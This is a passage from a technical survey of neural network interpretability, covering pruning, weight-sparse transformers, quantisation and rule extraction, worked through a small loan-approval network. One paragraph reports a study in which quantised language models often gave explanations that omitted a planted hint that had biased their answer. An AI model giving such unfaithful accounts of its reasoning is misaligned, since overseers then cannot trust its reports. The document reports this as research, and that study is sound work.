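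The outline test assumes that a network ought to rely on the object. If a network recognises a fish partly by the net around it, an accurate map will highlight the net and score badly. Something similar may have happened with the paper's photograph of a fish. As pruning progressed, ResNet-50's prediction changed from sturgeon to chameleon to Komodo dragon, and the maps increasingly highlighted the scales and the pattern of the net. These maps look worse, but they may accurately show what the network relied on after pruning had made it worse.

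Cassano and colleagues also cite von Rad and Seuffert (2024), who found no significant relationship between the pruning rate and the interpretability of GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Together, these results support the modest claim that removing 10–30% of the weights may make the maps cleaner for some image networks. Most of the connections are still in place at that level, so this isn't the large simplification expected from the argument from sparsity.

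### Networks trained to be sparse

An alternative is to limit the number of connections during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

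The motive for making a network sparse comes from a theory called superposition, which holds that ordinary networks represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit takes part in many concepts at once. Limiting each unit to a few connections makes it harder to spread a concept over many units, so training should favor keeping each concept in one place.

To check this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they trained on-off switches, much as Zhang later did, to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

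The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough for a person to follow completely. It works in two steps:

1. Two units in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer copies information from the opening mark to the end of the string. Attention heads choose where to copy from by comparing a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier one. Here the query is roughly constant and the key comes from the first unit, so the head selects the opening mark. What it copies is the output of the second unit, which favours a double mark if positive and a single mark if negative.

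The components in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of those edges. Only some of the nodes mean the same thing across all the training text.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts a double bracket when the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method should fail on very long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average, and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should also cause errors. Both predictions were correct for the full model, and the long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Predicting unfamiliar mistakes is a much harder test of an explanation than matching the network on ordinary inputs.

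These are favourable examples. The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day. The bracket circuit is also less self-contained than the first. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and some components not shown in the diagram have another 1,217.

The figure of 16 refers to edges, and Zhang's pruned circuits also had fewer edges, by factors of three and nine. A network with fewer weights per node will tend to have fewer edges in its circuits even if it uses just as many nodes. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Still, a circuit of 12 nodes is tiny whether one counts nodes or edges, and no circuit in Zhang's pruned models is nearly as small, although recognising an alligator is much harder than matching a quotation mark.

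The circuits may also be unfaithful to the model. Gao and colleagues trained their switches to get the right answers, and the same practice let Zhang's switches learn rules the model doesn't use. Deleting only the circuit's nodes from the full model ruins its performance, so the model does rely on those nodes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding the other nodes at their averages is a lenient test. A stricter test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, and in early experiments their circuits did much worse on it.

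The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a given total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They expect that models trained this way will never match the most capable dense ones, and they suggest using them to study mechanisms that dense models may share.

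### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover a weight's role across all kinds of text.

They set one weight to zero and found the places in a sample of text where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. One successful guess was "the current word is *import* or *from*".

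To score a guess, they deleted the weight and restored it only at the places where the guess applies, then only at the places where it doesn't. Let L be the original loss, L_del the loss without the weight, and L_yes and L_no the losses in the two partial restorations. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_yes − L) / (L_del − L)

inverse = 1 − (L_no − L) / (L_del − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

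Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the guess applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A guess passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half the positions. Without that limit, a guess could score well just by applying almost everywhere. A guess that picks positions at random within the limit scores about 0.5 at best.

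With so many guesses per weight, some will pass by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each winning guess on new text. For their strictest measure, they required a reliably high average over ten further samples.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (the Gao model) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
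| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, which have the same architecture. Reliable descriptions are about six times as common in the sparse one. This may be partly because each weight in a sparse model affects the loss more. Deleting a single weight from a dense model often changes the loss by less than the noise. But the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects on the loss, so this can't be the whole explanation.

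Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters are explainable because they include the zero weights, whose explanation is trivial: they do nothing. By that standard, any network with 90% of its weights pruned would be at least 90% explainable.

The test may also miss weights whose role is hard to express as a short program about nearby words. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the programs could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. A passing score shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

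### Why the timing of sparsity might matter

Zhang hypothesises that training under a sparsity limit can organise the computation around that limit, while pruning removes weights from a computation that formed without one. This would explain why trained sparsity gives small circuits and pruning does not. Wanda and magnitude pruning also score weights without regard to class, so they do nothing to separate one class from another.

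A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that two units, with no activation function, compute

a = collateral + default

b = collateral − default

Later units can still recover both facts, since a + b is twice the collateral value and a − b is twice the default value, but neither a nor b has a simple meaning. All four weights have magnitude 1, so magnitude gives no basis for choosing which two to delete. Removing default from a and collateral from b would leave one fact in each unit, and retraining could repair the rest of the network. Removing collateral from both would lose that fact altogether. If training allows only two weights but can try different pairs, reducing the error will favour a pair that preserves both facts.

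The experiments differed in whether a deleted connection could come back. Gao and colleagues let the choice of non-zero weights change throughout training, while Zhang kept the deleted weights at zero and retrained only briefly. Gao and colleagues also added units, which pruning can't do, and found that this improved both the predictions and the circuits when the number of non-zero weights was held fixed, perhaps because concepts had more room to separate.

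All of this fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly. The studies also differ in the kind of data, the difficulty of the tasks, the level of sparsity (at most 90% in one and up to 99.9% in the other) and what was counted. The kind of data probably isn't the full explanation. Zhang cites Golechha and colleagues (2025), who trained image networks to form clusters of units and obtained smaller class circuits, although the clusters were no more specialised by class.

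Small circuits can also come from a model that wasn't trained to be sparse. Yan and colleagues (2026) took a language model trained without any limit on its connections, rewrote its weights as sparse factors, and found smaller circuits at matched fidelity. Their method creates new units, whereas pruning keeps the old ones, and this difference could matter more than when the sparsity is imposed. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would remove most of the differences between the studies other than timing.

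## Quantisation: rounding parameters to a few values

Quantisation rounds each of a network's parameters to the nearest of a few allowed values. As with pruning, the main purpose is to save memory and time. A model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation can also help with explanation, because rounding makes similar weights equal and turns very small ones into zeros, which leaves a reader less to keep track of.

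### The size of the rounding error

A uniform quantiser has one setting, the step s. It divides a parameter by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and multiplies back:

q(w) = s · round(w / s)

With a step size of 0.5, the weight of 2.1 on income is 4.2 steps, which rounds to 4 steps, or 2.0. The error is never more than half a step, because every number lies within half a step of a multiple of the step size.

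In practice, the number of bits determines the step. A computer can store 2^b different whole numbers in b bits, such as −8 to 7 in 4 bits. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, gives each unit its own step:

s = (largest |w| in the unit) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The largest weight in h1 is 2.1, so the step at 4 bits is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3, and the weights 2.1, 1.9 and 0.1 become 2.1, 1.8 and 0. At 8 bits the step is about 0.017, and the landline's weight becomes 0.099 instead of 0. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step. A single very large weight widens the step for every other weight in its unit, which can round the small ones to 0.

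The errors add up inside a unit. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors in the weights, and e_b is the error in the bias, then the unit's total changes by

e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + e_b

Suppose this sum has 1,200 terms, every input is 1, and the rounding step is s. Rounding can change the total by as much as 600 steps, but only if every error is as large as possible and has the same sign. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, each has a standard deviation of s/√12, and their sum has a standard deviation of s·√(1,200/12), or 10 steps. For units with many inputs, rounding therefore usually changes the sum much less than it does in the worst case.

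### Rounding the loan network

With a step of 0.5 for every parameter, the loan network becomes

h1 = ReLU(2 x1 + 2 x2 − 3)

h2 = ReLU(2 x4 − 1)

y = 2 h1 − 3 h2 − 0.5

All 16 decisions stay the same. For an applicant with income and collateral, the errors in h1 are −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, so the total drops only from 1.1 to 1.0. As with pruning, the two weights of 0.1 become 0.

Equal weights are easier to read because they let the reader count instead of calculate. For example, a unit with a bias of −9 and ten yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 2, is active whenever at least five of the inputs are 1. With ten different weights, the reader might have to work through 1,024 combinations to find out when the unit is active. Some rule-extraction methods therefore average similar weights, which gives rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

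With a step of 5, only two parameters stay nonzero, the bias of h1 and the weight from h2 to the output, which both become −5. The output is then 0 for every applicant, so the bank refuses everyone, including the two applicants it previously approved.

A smaller step isn't always safer, though. A step of 1.5 also loses both approvals, because the three errors in h1 (−0.6, −0.4 and −0.1) exactly cancel the total of 1.1. A step of 2.1 leaves all 16 decisions unchanged.

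### Correcting the errors, or training around them

Post-training quantisation rounds a finished network, usually with the help of a small sample of data. GPTQ, a widely used method for language models, came out in 2022 from a team that included Frantar and Alistarh, who later wrote SparseGPT. It rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded, using the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula with the rounding error in place of the whole weight:

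adjustment = −(w_q − q(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × column q of H⁻¹

Pruning is the special case in which q(w_q) is 0. As in SparseGPT, the aim is to keep each layer's outputs on the sample close to the originals.

The correction can make h1 active again at a step of 1.5. Suppose every applicant in the sample has either both income and collateral or neither, and none has a landline. Rounding the income weight from 2.1 to 1.5 lowers the total by 0.6 for everyone who has both. GPTQ would add that 0.6 to the collateral weight, bringing it to 2.5, which rounds to 3.0. With the bias at −3.0, the total for these applicants is 1.5, so the unit is active. But the collateral weight is now twice the income weight, although the two were almost equal in the original network. Error correction preserves what a layer computes on the sample, but it can make the individual weights more misleading.

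Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights throughout training, so that the rest of the network can adapt. But a small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the loss doesn't change either and can't be used to work out which direction to adjust the weight. A common solution, the straight-through estimator, keeps an unrounded copy of each weight. The network calculates with the rounded weights, and training applies the resulting adjustments to the unrounded copies as if there had been no rounding. Small adjustments accumulate until a copy crosses a rounding boundary and its rounded value changes.

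Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses this method to train networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. A copy above 1/3 counts as 1, one below −1/3 counts as −1, and anything in between counts as 0. A copy at 0.30 therefore has no effect on the output, but if training moves it to 0.35, the network uses a weight of 1. Each unit adds some inputs, subtracts others and ignores the rest. Other networks allow only −1 and 1, so their units can't ignore an input. Most work on such networks aims for cheaper hardware rather than readable weights.

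Storing a large language model in 4 bits helps a reader much less. Each weight has one of 16 values, but there are as many weights, units and connections as before. Rounding doesn't necessarily make weights equal where that would help. For example, the two main weights in h1 are 2.1 and 1.8 at 4 bits. Because each unit has its own step, the same stored number can represent different weights in different units. The activations still vary continuously, so nobody can list all the inputs a unit might receive.

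### Turning a binary unit into logic

Listing all the cases becomes possible when the activations are binary. A unit whose inputs and output can only be 0 or 1 is a Boolean function, which means that AND, OR and NOT are enough to describe it exactly. In the rounded loan network (step 0.5), both hidden units happen to be of this kind. This is the full table for h1:

| Income (x1) | Collateral (x2) | Total | h1 |
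|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So h1 is "income AND collateral". The same exercise shows that h2 is simply "default", and that the output is above 0 only when h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Substituting the first two results into the third gives the whole network:

approve = income AND collateral AND NOT default

This formula agrees with the rounded network for every possible applicant, so it doesn't need to be tested on a sample. It can also be drawn as a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, with identical branches merged. In the diagram for the loan network, the questions cover income, then collateral, then default, and the first unfavourable answer leads to refusal.

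The limit is size. A table doubles in length with each extra input, and the formula can also become very long. Writing "at least 10 of these 20 facts are true" as a list of AND conditions joined by OR takes 184,756 conditions, one for each way of choosing ten facts. A decision diagram for the same function has only 110 questions, because it only has to keep track of how many facts have been true so far. For some other functions, even the smallest diagram is enormous.

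Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, similarly consider networks with binary weights much more complex than rule-based models, and their operations harder to understand than logical ones. They instead propose a network that alternates layers of AND units and OR units. A weight of 1 includes an input in a unit's operation and a weight of 0 leaves it out. To make training possible, they let the weights vary between 0 and 1 and use a smooth version of AND, the product of 1 − w(1 − h) over all inputs h with weights w. They also round a random selection of the weights during training, so that the network works almost as well once all the weights are rounded.

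### Truth-table networks

A network can have an exact translation into logic without binary weights. The hidden units of the loan network would have the same tables with their original weights if each returned 1 when its total was positive and 0 otherwise. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) introduces TT-rules, a method that relies on this. It builds a network from small blocks, each with binary inputs, a binary output and real-valued weights. Each block has at most nine inputs, so its table has at most 512 rows, and a standard algorithm reduces the table to a short formula.

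In one example, a block has four inputs, so its table has 16 rows. The output is 1 only when the fourth input is 1 and the others are 0. The network applies the block to several groups of neighbouring inputs, and each group gives a different rule. For one group, the rule is "born in the UK, not born in the US, not married and did not go to university". Since nobody is born in both countries, the method can drop the second condition. Each rule adds or subtracts points, and the total decides the answer.

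Benamira and colleagues tested a large and a small version on data about reoffending (Compas), US income (Adult) and home-equity credit (HELOC). The table compares both versions with a generalised linear model built from rules. "Size" is the combined length of all the rules.

| Data | Large TT-rules | Small TT-rules | Generalised linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 68.7%, 42 rules, size 4,893 | 66.4%, 13 rules, size 155 | 68.5%, 16 rules, size 20 |
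| Adult | 85.1%, 288 rules, size 22,896 | 84.2%, 130 rules, size 673 | 85.2%, 16 rules, size 23 |
| HELOC | 73.3%, 807 rules, size 103,763 | 72.7%, 82 rules, size 574 | 73.2%, 104 rules, size 104 |

The large version is about as accurate as the linear model, but its rules are hundreds of times longer in total. Although the 807 rules describe the network exactly, their combined size is over 100,000, which is too much for anyone to read. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model offers a better trade-off on these data, but argue that their method scales further because the linear model failed to converge on genetic data with more than 20,000 inputs. On one such dataset, TT-rules produced 9,472 rules and an accuracy of 83.5%, almost the same as the 83.3% of an ordinary linear model.

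The final rule sets aren't always exact, either. Benamira and colleagues shorten them by merging blocks whose outputs are nearly identical or nearly opposite, which can change some answers. Together, all their simplifications reduced accuracy on the Adult dataset from 84.6% to 84.2% and total size from 909 to 673.

One model for the Adult data has only four rules, few enough to read in full, and an accuracy of 83.6%. One of the rules depends on whether a person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, and it can only subtract points. Benamira and colleagues conclude from this rule that the model would probably do badly in South America, a weakness that test accuracy on American data would not reveal.

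### Łukasiewicz networks

Binary logic fits awkwardly with quantities such as blood pressure. Łukasiewicz logic allows any degree of truth from 0 to 1 and defines the basic operations by arithmetic:

NOT a = 1 − a

a AND b = max(0, a + b − 1)

a OR b = min(1, a + b)

A unit can perform these operations exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its activation function clips its total to the range 0 to 1. If p of its weights are 1 and n are −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an AND of all its inputs, with a NOT in front of those that have negative weights. A bias of n makes it an OR of the same terms. The loan policy needs only one unit. Income and collateral have weights of 1, default has a weight of −1, and the bias is 1 − 2 = −1. An applicant whose income is steady to degree 0.8 and whose collateral is adequate to degree 0.9, with no default, scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7.

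Whole-number weights alone do not guarantee that a unit computes a simple logical operation such as AND or OR. If three inputs have weights of 1, a bias of −2 gives AND and a bias of 0 gives OR, but a bias of −1 gives neither. Leandro's method tries every possible way of splitting such a unit into smaller ones and, if no split is exact, keeps the closest approximation.

Leandro compared three ways of training these networks on six small datasets with up to 111 inputs. The straight-through estimator produced whole-number weights in all ten trials on every dataset, but its average accuracy was only 57% to 70%. The second method penalises weights far from −1, 0 and 1, and on five datasets the networks it trained gave the same answer for every case. The third method, which combines the older Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm with connections that skip a layer, produced the only formula in the study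 that needed no approximation.

That formula comes from MONK-3, an artificial robot-classification task, and means roughly "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour". It is right in 97.2% of test cases, but it came from a single trial, and the average accuracy over ten trials was 71.4%. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the data, but a missing clause seems more likely. The true rule for MONK-3 also covers any robot with a green jacket and a sword, and exactly 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%, meet only that condition.

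A second formula predicts heart disease from five of 22 inputs, including blood pressure and the number of narrowed vessels. Leandro reports 85.0% accuracy on 61 patients. But the results table for the same data and training method lists 60.0% with no variation across ten trials, which is inconsistent with a trial at 85%. The link between units and logic is mathematically sound, but the evidence that training can find accurate networks of this kind is still weak.

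### Whether an explanation survives quantisation

People often study a model at full precision and then use a quantised copy, so it matters whether an explanation of the original also applies to the copy. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantisation had little effect on some simple counts. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of the units were inactive on all the test text at 16 bits, and the figure was almost the same at 8 and 4 bits.

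Singh and Sajjad also used Integrated Gradients to count the units that contributed most to answers on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. At 4 bits, the number rose by 14% in Phi-2 (from 966 to 1,104) and fell by 25% in Mistral-7B (from 1,487 to 1,113). They suggest that quantisation makes small models rely on more units and large models on fewer. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only five models on one dataset, and the count rose in one of the larger models, Llama-2-7B. The counts also can't show whether the same units still have the same functions.

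Duan tested this more directly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features are easier to interpret than single units. Duan ran the same text through the original model and a rounded copy, applied the same autoencoder to both, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two models correlated above 0.9.

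| Bits | Average weight error, Gemma-2-2B | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.5% | 12.4% |

Most of the features lost at 6 bits were degraded rather than destroyed, so the count depends on the threshold for survival. With a threshold of 0.8, 80% of Pythia's features survived at 6 bits instead of 62%. Features that never become strongly active were the most vulnerable. Magnitude pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount damaged mostly the same features.

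Duan stresses that this damage may not show up in perplexity, since Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% at 7 bits while 18.7% of its features fell below the threshold. But Gemma's perplexity was already very high before rounding (459 by this measure and 46 by a better one), so a small improvement means little. Duan also rounded without correcting errors, so the 4-bit figures may be too pessimistic for methods that do, such as GPTQ.

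A model's output can also understate the damage from rounding because other parts compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In Pythia-410M, they rounded only the ten attention heads that contribute most to retrieving the right name, using 4 bits and a deliberately poor step size. These heads' contribution to the score for "Mary" over "John" fell by 1.70, but the final score fell by only 0.54, partly because some later heads normally lower the correct name's score and do so less when its signal is weaker.

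Larger models compensated less. Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads from each model to take away 0.5 of this score. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still down by about 0.38. Even if a small quantised model agrees with the original, the mechanism behind its answers may have changed.

Experiments on image classifiers distinguish whether a quantised model's explanation resembles the original model's from whether it is faithful to the quantised model. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) rounded the parameters of five networks with a method that, like GPTQ, is designed to preserve each layer's outputs. They mapped the important image regions with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. For DenseNet161, the maps at 4 bits had a correlation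 of 0.98 with those at full precision. The correlation was 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.56 at 4 bits for ResNet18, and only 0.23 and 0.11 for EfficientNet-B0.

Rabbi and colleagues also deleted and restored the highlighted regions and measured how the network's confidence changed. By this test, the new maps were mostly about as faithful as the old ones, although VGG19's LIME maps became somewhat less faithful at 4 bits. An old map may therefore be wrong for the quantised network even when a new one would be faithful. The tasks were easy, with only two classes each, and LIME works from random samples, so some of the disagreement between maps may be noise.

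Quantisation could also affect the explanations that language models write for their own answers, although these don't come from taking the network apart. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compared six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters at full precision and after three kinds of quantisation, at 4 and 8 bits. On automatic measures, average scores fell by at most 4.4% for quality and 3.9% for faithfulness. Ratings by 48 people for coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5%.

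One result differs greatly from the averages. Wang and colleagues planted a hint in the prompt that biased the model's answer, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the hint. Qwen2.5-14B passed this test 90% of the time at full precision but only 42% after GPTQ at 4 bits. It scored 92% with GPTQ at 8 bits and 93% with AWQ, another 4-bit method. On a second measure, which compares the inputs that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation, the same 4-bit GPTQ model scored slightly better than the original.

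## From one unit's weights to an if-then rule

Most trained units have too many inputs for a truth table, so rule extraction works from their weights instead.

The basic idea is to treat every unit as a switch that is on when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds its threshold. If the units that feed into it are also switches, with values of 0 or 1, each connection contributes its whole weight or nothing. Each combination of inputs that pushes the sum past the threshold, whatever the values of the other inputs, gives one rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, add a second assumption, that training doesn't change what a unit stands for. Without it, a rule such as "if x1 and x2, then h1" is of little use, because nobody knows what h1 means.

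### Searching for combinations

The simplest search, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, tests single inputs first, then pairs, then larger sets. It discards any rule that only adds conditions to a shorter one. For h1 in the loan network, the threshold is 2.9 and the weights are 2.1 (income), 1.9 (collateral) and 0.1 (landline). No single weight reaches the threshold. Income and collateral add up to 4.0, and the other two pairs total less than 2.9, so the only rule is "if income and collateral, then h1".

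An input with a negative weight can only help by being absent, so it appears in rules only after a "not". For each set of positive weights that passes the threshold, SUBSET then searches for the smallest sets of negative weights that could cancel the surplus. The rule requires every input in the positive set and rules out each cancelling set. For h2, the weight of 2.0 on default exceeds the threshold of 1.0 by 1.0. The only negative weight, −0.1 on income, can't cancel that, so the rule is "if default, then h2".

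A unit with inputs B, C, D and E, weights of 2, 2, 2 and −2 and a threshold of 3 needs four rules. B and C together exceed the threshold by 1, which E would cancel, so the first rule is "B and C and not E". The other two pairs of positive inputs give similar rules. All three positive inputs together exceed the threshold by 3, which E can't cancel, so the fourth rule is "B and C and D".

In *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020) avoid the second search by removing the negative weights at the start. Since −2E equals 2(not E) − 2, they can replace E with "not E", make its weight positive and raise the threshold by 2. The unit is then on when 2B + 2C + 2D + 2(not E) is above 5, so at least three of the four conditions must hold.

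SUBSET has the same problem as a truth table, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra input. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 4.5. It takes at least five active inputs to exceed the threshold, so there are 252 rules, one for each way of choosing five inputs from ten. SUBSET also has to test all 385 smaller combinations before it finds one that works.

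Every practical version therefore stops early. Saito and Nakano, who published a similar search in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. They still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. On the ten-input unit, the search would find no rules with this limit. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules per unit, which keeps the rule set manageable, but its output can then differ from the network's.

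### The M-of-N algorithm

Together, the 252 rules are equivalent to a single rule that the unit is on when at least five of the ten inputs are 1. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's output was full of patterns like this and designed an algorithm, MofN, that looks for them directly. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of N listed conditions do. It is an AND if M equals N and an OR if M is 1.

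The algorithm has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** Put each of a unit's weights in its own group, then keep merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average.** Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. **Eliminate.** Delete groups that can never decide whether the unit is on. Then go through the training examples and delete any group that none of them needs.
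4. **Optimise the biases.** Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the biases, using a steeper activation function so that units behave more like switches.
5. **Extract.** Write each unit as a rule with a threshold and the few remaining weights.
6. **Simplify.** Replace the weights with M-of-N conditions where possible. If this would take more than five rules, keep the weighted version.

In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik work through a unit with a threshold of 10.9 and seven inputs. Three weights are close to 6 and four are close to 1, and after clustering and averaging they become 6.1 and 1.1. The four small weights add up to 4.4. Adding one large weight gives 10.5, which is still below the threshold, while two large weights alone give 12.2. The small weights therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule is that it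 activates if at least 2 of the 3 inputs with large weights are active.

When two groups survive, the last step may produce several rules. Suppose a unit is on if

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Two from the first group are enough. So are one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. These three rules replace the weighted sum exactly.

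Averaging is less safe because it can change which inputs switch the unit on. Consider four inputs with weights of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 and a threshold of 2.1. The algorithm merges all four weights and gives each a value of 1.1, so any two inputs now switch the unit on, including the two with original weights of 1.0, which previously did not. Retraining the bias can't repair this, because with equal weights either every pair switches the unit on or none does.

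Liu and colleagues test for M-of-N rules without averaging. A unit with only positive weights follows an M-of-N rule over all its inputs if its M smallest weights together reach the threshold and its M − 1 largest weights together do not. In their example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the sum must equal or exceed a threshold of 0.8. The two smallest weights add up to 0.8 and the largest alone is 0.5, so the rule is "2 of 5", which replaces ten conjunctions (rules that join their conditions by AND).

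Their test can miss a rule that covers only some of the inputs. With weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29, the unit is on exactly when at least three of the first six inputs are 1. The seventh input never affects the result, but it makes the test fail, so their algorithm returns a long nested formula instead. The elimination step in MofN would remove that input first, so the two methods could work well together.

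### The loan network's rule

MofN easily extracts rules from the hidden units of the loan network. In h1, the weights of 2.1 and 1.9 are close enough to merge into a group with an average of 2.0, and the landline's weight of 0.1 is too small to affect whether the unit activates. This gives "2 of income and collateral", the same rule that SUBSET found. For h2, only the default remains.

The output unit needs more care because the hidden units aren't true switches. When h1 is on, it is 1.1 or 1.2, depending on the landline. When h2 is on, it is 0.9 or 1.0, depending on income. Putting these ranges into y = 2 h1 − 3 h2 − 0.5 gives four cases:

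| h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −0.5 |
| On (1.1 to 1.2) | Off | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Off | On (0.9 to 1.0) | −3.5 to −3.2 |
| On (1.1 to 1.2) | On (0.9 to 1.0) | −1.3 to −0.8 |

The output is positive only when h1 is on and h2 is off. Substituting the rules for the two hidden units gives

if x1 and x2 and not x4, then approve

This rule gives the right decision for all 16 applicants. It is the same formula as for the rounded network, but this time the network keeps its original weights.

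The last range in the table is slightly too wide. A value of −1.3 would require h1 to be 1.1 while h2 is 1.0, but h1 is on only for applicants with a steady income, and for them h2 is at most 0.9. The true range is −1.0 to −0.8. The error doesn't matter here because both ranges are entirely negative.

### When units are not binary

The ranges were narrow because the inputs could only be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the bank can score income and collateral anywhere from 0 to 1. An applicant with 0.75 on both, no landline and no default has h1 = 0.1, so h1 is on, but y is −0.3 and the bank refuses. "h1 is on" no longer guarantees approval, so a correct rule has to specify how much income and collateral are enough.

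Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents validity interval analysis, a method for proving such rules. It gives each unit an interval that its activation must stay within, then narrows the intervals in two phases. The forward phase calculates the lowest and highest values a unit can reach, given the intervals of the units before it. The backward phase uses a unit's interval to work out which values the earlier units could have had. Both phases use linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints.

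To prove a rule, Thrun assumes that its conditions hold but its conclusion is false, and looks for a contradiction. For the rule "if income and collateral are at least 0.9 and default is at most 0.2, then approve", this means assuming that y is 0 or less. The lowest possible h1 is 2.1 × 0.9 + 1.9 × 0.9 − 2.9 = 0.7. The total in h2 is always negative, so h2 is 0. The output y is therefore at least 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9, which contradicts the assumption. This proves the rule for all of the infinitely many applicants it covers.

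The backward phase can show what all approved applicants have in common. If y is above 0, then h1 must be above 0.25, because h2 can only lower the output. The weighted inputs of h1 must then exceed 3.15, which requires an income score above about 0.55 even with full collateral and a landline. By the same reasoning, the collateral score must be above 0.5.

A rule can be true even if the method finds no contradiction. The method treats each layer separately, so it can include combinations of activations that never occur together, like the one behind the −1.3 in the table. Thrun acknowledges that it can therefore miss correct rules, but any rule it proves holds for the network.

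The proof procedure needs candidate rules to test. One approach starts with a rule that covers only a single training case and widens the intervals for its inputs as long as the proof still works. Another starts with the rule that every case is in the class and splits it into narrower rules whenever the proof fails.

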